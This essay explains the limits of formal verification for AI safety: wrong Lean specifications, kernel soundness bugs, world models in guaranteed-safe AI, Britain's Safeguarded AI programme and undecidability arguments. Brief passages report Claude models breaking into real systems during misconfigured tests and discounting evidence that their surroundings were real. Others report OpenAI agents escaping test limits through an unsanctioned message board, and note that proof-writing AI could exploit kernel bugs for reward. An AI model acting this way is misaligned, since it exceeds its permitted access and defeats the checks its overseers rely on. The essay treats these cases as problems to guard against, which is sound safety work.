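In 48 of the 80 tasks, the author had made a mistake in expressing the idea in Lean. The most common mistake, made in 15 tasks, was writing "and" instead of "implies". Take the requirement "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest entry". With "and", it becomes "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest entry". That is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can meet it for every list. In 12 tasks, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from the way the author intended. In 21 tasks, the author had misinterpreted the English description.

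Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the wrong specifications. In 34 cases, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met a wrong specification. This happened more often when the mistake made the specification weaker. Even a proof that two specifications are equivalent can be worthless, because CLEVER's test accepts any two specifications that no program can satisfy. Claude produced two such proofs.

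In another 13 tasks the reference was sound, but Claude never matched it because the description allowed more than one reading. Most of the differences involved unusual inputs. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) uses language models and automated tests to find formulas that match English sentences, and notes that two different formulas can be faithful to the same sentence. The person who wrote the sentence can often choose between them, but more proof search won't help.

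### The wrong definition

A statement can look right but mean the wrong thing because of a definition it depends on. Suppose an AI proves that a program opens only files inside the folder `/work`, and the specification defines "inside" to mean that the file's path begins with `/work/`. The path `/work/../keys` begins that way, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the path leads outside the folder.

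A reader could find this mistake in a minute, but some statements depend on far more text. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The theorem's statement takes about five lines but depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not in Mathlib. They include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

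The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If someone had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition that is too broad wouldn't make the theorem false. If one entry accidentally covered every group, the theorem would be trivially true.

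### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that translating mathematical text faithfully into a formal language is harder than any computational problem. Their argument starts with a textbook whose author has a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and makes these claims:

1. N is the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ.
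2. r = 1/(N + 1).
3. Obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra holds for any number r, but r exists only if N does. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. Lean's standard function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so N becomes 0 and r becomes 1. A translation of the proof can then compile even though the N and r in the text do not exist.

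Bastounis and colleagues therefore require a faithful translator to refuse the text whenever N does not exist. With nine or more unknowns, no program can always tell whether N exists. For a single n, a program can search for a solution, but if there is none, the search may run forever. Deciding whether there is a solution is, in general, as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem would have to try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found N, and it would never finish if N did not exist. More complicated definitions lead to even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

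The theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly and always decides correctly when to refuse, but a translator can still sometimes ask the author whether N exists. It can also leave the question open by writing a Lean definition that requires a proof that N exists before anyone uses N. The code then compiles without anyone having solved the equation, and the existence of N appears as an explicit assumption. Bastounis and colleagues would not count this as a faithful translation if N turned out not to exist, but it is enough for someone who wants to know exactly what a proof depends on.

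Ordinary specifications also rarely contain such hidden questions. "No refund exceeds what the customer paid" mentions two amounts in the shop's records. The theorem is about all possible texts, but the shop only needs to formalize this one correctly. People can restate the formal version in words, try it on a few orders and correct it if it gives the wrong answer.

A simpler point in the same paper matters more for specifications. A successful proof does not show that the statement was translated correctly. If an AI is supposed to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "prime" instead of "odd", Lean will still accept a valid proof of the mistranslated statement.

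Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. In one, an estimate uses four extra derivatives of a function in the written proof but requires five in Lean. The Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, as they acknowledge, but not that the written argument is. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, also have little doubt about the result, though they find most of the written proof incomprehensible. Such mismatches matter to mathematicians, who want to learn from the argument, but less to someone verifying software, who needs a faithful statement and can accept any valid proof of it.

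Other AI models cannot yet reliably check the translation. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book. A Lean user who read them concluded that the true figure was 0%.

### Hidden assumptions

Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author who adds a false axiom can prove anything from it. Uses of `sorry` and added axioms are easy to detect, because the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including `sorry`.

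In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files, six of them deceptive, including some that appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5. All seven compile. Listing the axioms each proof uses exposes two of the deceptive files, and running the kernel again on the finished proof exposes a third. The other three rely on misleading definitions or types. They pass every automatic check, including a second kernel, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice the deception.

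Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator that automates part of the work of checking an AI's proof. The user writes the statement in one file and the AI supplies its proof in another. Comparator confirms that the AI proved the same statement and used only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. This prevents the AI from changing the theorem unnoticed, but the user's statement may still not express what they meant.

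Some assumptions are part of the theorem itself. A proof of "If the distance sensor never fails, the robot never hits anyone" may need no unusual axioms, so the list of axioms would not show the assumption about the sensor. The reader has to notice the "if" and decide whether the sensor is reliable enough.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. The proof was wrong, but Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

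*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), describes a flaw in how Lean's kernel checked some type declarations. Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "natural number" or "proof of statement P", and the kernel checks that the types fit together. Users can declare types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle such a declaration, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. If a parameter of the original type did not appear in that type's data, the kernel left the parameter out of the auxiliary type and never checked it.

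Someone could put a badly typed expression there and use it to prove False, the statement that is never true. Every statement follows from False, so the bug let people "prove" anything. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression, but a program can bypass the front end and send a declaration straight to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

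Nanoda checked the parameter that the official kernel missed, but the old version had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week earlier. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. He believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. An up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

Computer scientists disagree about how much a second checker helps. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He would rather keep more of the machinery outside the kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used a specialised AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second checker makes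 attacks harder, but because the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, it doesn't show how often a second checker would catch an error in an ordinary proof.

Several checkers can still share a mistake. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had adapted that part of the code from the kernel. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted a different bogus proof, described in Lean's August release notes (Lean, 2026). The same release fixed a memory fault in Lean's runtime that someone could have used to construct a proof of False on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The fault did not affect nanoda, which doesn't use that runtime.

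These bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs. If an AI is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its work, exploiting a bug in the kernel may be easier than proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had not yet seen an agent try this without being told to, but concludes that the real solution is a checker that has itself been proved correct.

Under Joachim Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a proof checker for Lean, called con-leche, and proved that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, and in November 2026 mathematicians used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what could still go wrong. The correctness proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. The compiler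 and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program could also have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. To go unnoticed, a compiler or runtime bug would then have to affect both versions in the same way.

### Making the trusted base smaller

By October 2026, a single Lean command could recheck a project with the official kernel and four others. This makes a kernel bug an unlikely source of error in most proofs, though de Moura warns that the current method will not scale to projects of a billion lines. Wrong specifications are now the more serious risk, and rechecking a proof with more kernels cannot detect them.

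Short specifications help most, because people only have to read the statement and its definitions, not the proof. The specifications and processor descriptions for the proofs about Signal's encryption are about 250 times shorter than the proofs themselves, but still as long as several novels. A sound checker would reject a faulty proof, but an error in the specifications or processor descriptions could invalidate what people conclude from the proofs.

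People have even less to read when a proof uses definitions from a reviewed library. Experts have checked Mathlib's definitions, and many people use them, so somebody is likely to notice if one is wrong. Avigad and colleagues argue for building such libraries carefully, even when AI does much of the work, because they consider a bad formalisation worse than none.

People can also test a specification before proving anything about it. They can list behaviour it should allow and behaviour it should forbid, then check that it classifies each example correctly. Such a test would catch the path `/work/../keys`. They can also ask for one program that meets the specification, which shows that it can be satisfied. On CLEVER, earlier researchers who tested the specifications with automatically generated examples flagged only 18 tasks. The audit found 80 faulty references, largely because its agents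 wrote a second specification from the same description and compared it with the reference. But comparison can miss a bug that both specifications share, as happened in a few tasks.

Each of these methods compares a formal statement with something else that people have written down, such as an example, a program or another statement. Somebody still has to decide whether the examples are the right ones and whether the result is what they wanted. This takes a minute for the midpoint of two positions in a list, but it may take an expert weeks for 5,600 lines of definitions. AI can produce such definitions much faster than experts can read them.

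## Can a proof cover what happens in the physical and social world?

An expert with enough patience can check thousands of lines of definitions against a textbook. A proof about a car or a patient also depends on a model of the world, which the expert cannot check just by reading it, because a clear and consistent model may still be wrong about the road or the patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that meets three conditions:

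1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, by means of a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable.
3. The world model covers every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and where possible it allows for more than can really happen.

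The guarantee applies to the AI together with the hardware and software around it, so the AI itself can remain a black box. The third condition is the hardest to meet. For example, if the guarantee is that a drug pump never gives an overdose, and a nurse can override the pump, the model has to include the nurse.

### From black boxes to the laws of physics

Dalrymple and colleagues rank both world models and specifications from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it succeeded.

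| Level | World model | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | That the future will resemble the data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Predictions that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from science | That the tests expose its mistakes |
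| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written by AI, that human experts audit in full | The experts |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Nothing about the surroundings |

"The program never requests more than 10 volts for the motor, whatever its sensors report" is a level 5 specification. Few statements about outcomes hold so generally, because the same voltage may move a robot safely across an empty room but drive it into a person in a crowded one.

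At level 4, a simplification is sound if it allows every outcome that the detailed physics allows. If physics allows a car to stop in anything from 31 to 38 metres under given conditions, then "the car stops within 40 metres" is sound, but "within 35 metres" is not. The main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation needed to build these simplified models and prove them sound.

Learned models raise a different problem, because many learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. In principle, a learner can avoid this by keeping every theory that fits the data and giving each a probability. Suppose it gives 90% to a theory in which an action causes harm once in 100,000 cases and 10% to a theory in which it causes harm once in 20. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, while a learner that kept only the likelier theory would estimate 0.001%, about 500 times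 lower. Exact calculations of this kind are usually intractable, so researchers approximate them.

A single system can use several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling sensors at level 5 and accepting weaker models for social effects.

### When the model is wrong

A short calculation shows how a proof weakens when its world model is imperfect. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system meets its specification in the model for n steps. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

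(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this is about 37%. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. A 99% guarantee for a whole day would require its model to be wrong at most about once in 86 million steps.

The true probability may be much higher, because many errors in a model do no harm. But the formula assumes that the chance of an error stays below ε at every step, given that the model has been right so far. If we know only that each step, considered alone, has a 0.1% chance of error, then every run of 1,000 steps might contain exactly one error, and we could guarantee nothing about a run of that length.

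An assumption can also be false from the start. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet. Using a world model without that connection, one could easily have proved that nothing Claude did could reach an outside system. No amount of proof search would have exposed the mistake, but trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment could have.

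Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a program monitor the system's surroundings while the system runs and switch to a cautious backup when the surroundings stop matching the model used in the proof. A reply from an outside address would be such a mismatch. The monitor should be separate from the AI, since Anthropic found that its AI models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

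An AI can also make a reasonable assumption false. The chair of a House of Commons committee recounts in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test in July 2026 by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Engineers can't rely much on an error rate measured in ordinary operation when agents search for gaps.

### Allowing for whatever people might do

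People are too complicated for a model that is both accurate and readable. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to specify a set of things each person might do without assigning probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, and to require a proof that covers every one of them.

The larger the set, the less the system can do. Suppose a car passes people who are standing 3 metres from its path. It takes half a second to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. If it relies on braking alone, it has to be able to stop before the fastest person in the set could reach its path:

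| The set allows people to | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at up to 1.5 metres per second | 2 seconds | 43 km/h |
| Jog at up to 3 metres per second | 1 second | 14 km/h |
| Run at up to 6 metres per second | 0.5 seconds | 0 km/h |

A proof that a car will not hit pedestrians does not cover a child who runs after a ball if it assumes that pedestrians only walk. Allowing for running would cover the child, but then the car could never drive past anyone. Engineers can ease this restriction with faster brakes, a barrier or a wider pavement, without changing which pedestrian behaviours the proof covers.

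Choosing a useful set of possible reader reactions is much harder for a chatbot. If the set includes every reaction, then any message might lead someone to hurt another person, and the only chatbot that can be proved safe is one that never answers. A smaller set would have to exclude some reactions, and nobody has a theory of psychology that could justify excluding them for millions of readers.

### Keeping a car on the road forever

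Researchers can already prove that a physical system containing a neural network stays safe in simple surroundings. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a model of a car on a straight road in a crosswind.

The road extends 3 units to each side of its centre line. At each step, the wind can change by at most 1, and the sensor that measures the car's sideways position can be off by at most 0.25. The network receives the last two readings and outputs a correction to the car's sideways velocity:

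- new position = position + velocity + new wind
- new velocity = velocity + correction

Let p be the previous position and p′ the current one. The car has just moved by p′ − p, and without a correction or a change in the wind it would move by the same amount again. Its next position is therefore

2p′ − p + correction + change in wind.

A correction of p − 2p′ would cancel everything except the change in wind. The network does not know the exact positions, so the best it can do is use the readings in their place. Its specification is that, for any two readings between −3.25 and 3.25, its output is within 1.25 of this ideal correction. The car's next distance from the centre line is then less than

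2 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3.

The four terms are the error in the current reading (which counts twice), the error in the previous reading, the network's deviation from the ideal correction and the change in wind. So the car is still on the road, its next reading is within 3.25, and the same argument works for every later step.

The complete proof has two parts. A network verifier proves that the network meets its specification, and a proof assistant such as Rocq checks that any controller meeting that specification keeps the car on the road. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to repeat the first part. Daggitt and colleagues carried out the second part in four proof assistants.

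Earlier tools analyze the network and its surroundings together, step by step. Their performance degrades quickly as the system becomes more complex or the period analyzed gets longer. They rarely get beyond a few hundred steps, and at ten steps a second, 300 steps cover half a minute.

Daggitt and colleagues also proved that a drug's concentration in a patient's blood, which changes continuously, stays within a limit. A network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, chooses each dose from the patient's current concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The doses are far enough apart that the concentration is already falling when the next one is due. The peak after a new dose is therefore at most the current concentration plus the peak the new dose would cause on its own. The network must keep this sum within the limit, so if the limit is 10 and the current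 concentration is 6, the new dose may add at most 4. A verifier proved that the network always follows this rule, and a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines shows that the rule prevents an overdose however many doses the patient receives.

These proofs hold for any length of time, but their world models are very simple. If the wind could change by 2 in one step, the sum for the car would be 4 instead of 3, and the proof would fail. The drug model treats the body as a single volume of blood that absorbs and eliminates the drug at fixed rates. A patient whose kidneys work more slowly than the model assumes could receive an overdose. The theorem also doesn't require the treatment to work, since a network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy it.

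Rocq does not check the network verifier's answer, so people have to trust the verifier. Daggitt and colleagues expect to close this gap with verifiers that output proofs. A more lasting difficulty is finding the condition that connects the verifier's answer to the Rocq proof, such as "within 1.25 of the ideal correction". For a network that steers by camera, the condition would have to define what a road looks like.

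### Machines that demand proofs

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a more ambitious proposal in 2023. Developers would require a powerful AI never to lie, escape or invent bioweapons, and would run a version only if it provably obeyed. Chips would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. They argued that no AI, however intelligent, could do what was provably impossible.

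The proposal includes hardware because attackers can defeat correct software by physical means. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring cells, which can reveal secret keys. In the plan Dalrymple and colleagues describe, engineers would start with simple components such as sensors, memory and processors, each with a proof based on physics. A component that detected tampering would erase its own keys. Engineers would then combine these components into larger systems, whose proofs would build on the proofs of the parts.

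Tegmark would also replace some neural networks with ordinary programs. In *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated tool that examined a small network that had learned to add, then wrote Python code to do the same thing. His team proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. He calls this a toy example, but he thinks it supports a law banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, similar to the rules for selling medicines.

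Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon have strong proofs about the physical world, and expects guarantees only about rough approximations of it over short periods. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

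The crosswind proof shows that guarantees can extend beyond short periods, but it is still about an approximation. Omohundro replied to Dickson that approximations can be good enough. Engineers build bridges that stand for centuries because they have precise design rules and know where their models are valid. If an AI designed a bridge, it could supply a proof that the design follows those rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI.

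Such a proof would protect people from careless or dishonest work. It would do less against a hostile designer, because the rules have worked for engineers who want their bridges to stand. An AI trying to make a bridge collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and still fails. Omohundro accepts that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful AI attackers. He wants formal models that cover everything a specified class of attackers can do, which requires someone to describe that class correctly.

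### Viruses and brains

The dispute is sharpest over biology. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people requires simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one year of its life would take nearly a billion billion times as much computation, even if every cell were that simple.

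Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise thinks that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular software testing tool, and supports formal verification as one method among several. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the world model in guaranteed safe AI has "just moved" the problem "around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly which dangers matter and what would prevent them.

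Omohundro proposes proving something much simpler. A DNA synthesiser could be built to make only sequences with a digital signature from a database of safe sequences or from a committee that oversees new research. Engineers would then just need to prove that the machine enforces this rule and that nobody can tamper with it unnoticed. This is far more realistic, but people would still have to judge which sequences are harmless.

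Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee instead of a false one.
- An AI can only threaten humanity if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if the world is predictable enough for that, good enough world models must be possible.
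- Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly.

The last reply is convincing, although a stated assumption can still be false. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI trying to cause harm needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's predictions may also come from a black box, which is only a level 1 world model.

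Dickson adds that, even with perfect laws, nobody could measure the starting conditions. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

A proof doesn't need exact measurements if it covers every starting point in a range, as the crosswind proof does. This works only if the range doesn't grow too quickly. If uncertainty about a position doubles at every step, one millimetre becomes about a kilometre after 20 steps, and the proof has to cover all of it. The car's network prevents such growth by correcting the car's position at every step, so nobody has to predict the wind. Omohundro similarly points out that conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a spring can move, so finding that limit doesn't require simulating the weight's path. No comparable law is known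 for a brain or an economy. An AI that kept people's reactions within a provable range would have to control people, which most specifications should forbid.

### Who would use such a system?

Even a correct proof applies only if it describes the machine in use. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that its circuits match the ones in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. A chatbot's user is even less able to check, because the computer is somewhere else. He concludes that proofs about physical systems will require intensive, continuous inspection. Hardware that detects tampering is meant to reduce the amount of inspection, but somebody has to inspect the factory that makes it.

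Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that provable software can compete. Ordinary programs are easier to verify than neural networks, but they will not match machine learning at what it does best, so some companies will keep using networks. Building AI tools that only give advice is not enough either. Anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot.

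The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues partly meets the first point, because it lets a network propose actions and requires a proof only for the result. Omohundro would deal with the second by having the robot reject any command that arrives without a proof. But this protects people only from robots that have such a check, and someone who controls a robot may remove the check or build a robot without one. Omohundro concedes that his final design requires all AIs to run on a single proved infrastructure, and that the period before that infrastructure is in place carries the greatest risk.

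Dickson also predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with world models. AI has since become far better at writing proofs, and AI agents now also help write exact descriptions of processors. But a processor has a manual that defines what each instruction does. An AI would have to discover the rules that govern a virus or an election, and some of that requires experiments as well as computation.

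### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has backed a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, that aims to build the tools for such proofs, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that would verify its actions.

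In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced in November 2025 that it was changing its Safeguarded AI programme. General AI models were improving so quickly that ARIA expected to achieve more by building better tools for them than by developing specialised models. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that it has moved £18 million from training models to building tools. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

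The planned tools have three main parts:

- A common mathematical language would describe systems that combine software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. A specification could, for example, limit how likely an action is to cause harm compared with doing nothing.
- A database would let many AI agents work on a proof at once and would store a theorem only after checking its proof.
- New interfaces would help people examine specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects these to become the main things people have to trust as AI takes over the search for proofs.

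The programme also funds research on how the people affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable. Possible uses include balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials, but the first priority is cybersecurity.

As of late 2026, the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its call for cybersecurity projects is open, and some of its theoretical projects have ended while others continue. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who worked on the crosswind and drug proofs, jointly leads one of the active projects. In September 2026, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the government how it would manage a conflict of interest after Matt Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA.

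Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs, which also follow exact rules. To prove that a server keeps its passwords secret, engineers can account for every message it might receive. It is much harder to prove that an AI agent never damages someone else's server, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered bug. That proof would need an exact description of every server the agent could reach.

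## Do impossibility theorems rule out verified AI?

An exact description of every server an agent could reach would not help if the proof itself were impossible. Some computer scientists argue that it is, based on a result Alan Turing proved in 1936.

Imagine a safety decider, a program that reads any other program and its input, always stops, and correctly answers whether running that program would harm people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, proved that no such decider can exist:

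1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write an agent that runs T on I in isolation, where it can do no harm, and then performs one harmful act.
3. If T eventually stops, the agent goes on to the harmful act. If T runs forever, the agent never gets that far. So the agent is harmful exactly when T stops.
4. A decider that could tell whether the agent is harmful could therefore tell whether T stops.

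This task is known as the halting problem, and Turing showed that no program can do it for every T and I. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of another program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". If we give D its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case.

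*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found no exception, but the conjecture remains unproved. An AI may prove it one day, which would show that this program is harmless. Better proof search can settle many such cases one by one, but it cannot produce a single method that settles them all.

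For a rule such as "never open the safe", a procedure can eventually detect every unsafe program by running it until the safe opens, but no procedure can eventually confirm that every safe program is safe. For "eventually answer every request", Pérez-Acle proves that neither kind of procedure exists. A program that answers one request may not answer the next, and a request that has waited a long time may still be answered.

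### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. A property is semantic if it depends only on which output a program gives for each input. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

The proof uses the same construction. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead). Pick a program G that has the property, and build a program that first runs T silently and then behaves like G. The new program has the property exactly when T stops.

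Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to intelligence as well as harm, and conclude that we may not be able to tell when a superintelligent machine exists. But they state the theorem for "any non-trivial property", omitting the word "semantic". That version is false, since it is easy to decide whether a program has more than 100 instructions. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence probably isn't semantic, because it depends partly on speed. Few people would have called ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question. Rice's theorem therefore does not show that intelligence is undecidable, though Fox adds that a property can be undecidable for other reasons.

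### Particular programs

The halting argument is about a decider that must handle every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (CSER, 2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, makes this its main objection. It points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

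Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, so proving it safe would mean proving every program safe. They also dismiss formal verification as useful only for highly restricted programs, arguing that problems such as epidemics and poverty require machines programmed in fully general languages.

A general language doesn't in itself prevent proof, since the libraries that Claude proved free of certain crashes are written in such languages. In reply to the other assumption, CSER says that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. But that restriction may be unnecessary. The proof about the seL4 kernel, for example, holds whatever programs run on it. In the halting argument, the agent is hard to judge only because nothing stands between T and the harmful act. If a separate program always blocks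 that act, a proof about that program needs no facts about T.

### Finite machines

The argument also depends on programs being able to run forever, but a single pass through a trained network always ends. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that if a network's input has L bits, a computer can try all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output. The question is therefore decidable, but trying every input is impractical for large inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.2 million bits, so the number of possible photographs has more than 360,000 digits. Verifiers avoid trying every input, but the problem is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks.

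The halting problem may apply again to an agent that runs a network repeatedly, keeps files and has no time limit. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that a deterministic language model that reads a bounded amount of text has only finitely many possible states. It then connects Google's Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory and shows that, with suitable prompts and no change to its weights, the model can carry out any computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that a language model can do this without external memory if it can write an unlimited chain of thought.

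Whether a question about a network is decidable can also depend on the network's arithmetic. According to *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), no algorithm can decide, for every transformer in a certain class, whether there is a text of any length that makes it give a particular answer. The question becomes decidable for some of these transformers if their numbers have a fixed size, as they do on real hardware, but answering it may take a very large amount of computation.

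Real computers also have finite memory. If a program with m bits of memory receives no new input and has not misbehaved after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will only repeat itself. Its safety is therefore decidable, but checking it this way could take 40 trillion years for a program with just 100 bits, at a billion steps a second. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take time of this order on at least one such program. The checker must also have at least roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

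### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues propose to build AI systems that are guaranteed to stop. Developers already cut off a language model's answer after a set number of tokens, and a similar limit could end an agent's whole run. An algorithm can then decide whether the system meets a computable requirement. Melo and colleagues stress that guaranteed stopping doesn't make the system aligned (meaning that it does what people intend), since a harmful program can also be built to stop.

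Their other proposal is to penalise the system more and more for continuing to run, until no reward outweighs the penalty. This is a weaker guarantee than a counter, which stops the agent whatever its network computes. The penalty only stops an agent that maximises its reward, which would have to be proved separately. Neither method undoes what the agent has already done. If it starts a program on someone else's server, that program may keep running after the agent stops.

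The time limit also has to be short. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit such as 2⁸⁰ steps, which they call tractable, but a machine running a billion steps a second would take 38 million years to reach it.

Finding out what a program will do within its time limit is not always faster by reading its code than by running it. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code. The program opens the safe if the checker approves it and does nothing if the checker rejects it. Any verdict reached with enough time left for the program to act is therefore wrong. A checker that is always right must take about as long on this program as running it to the time limit would.

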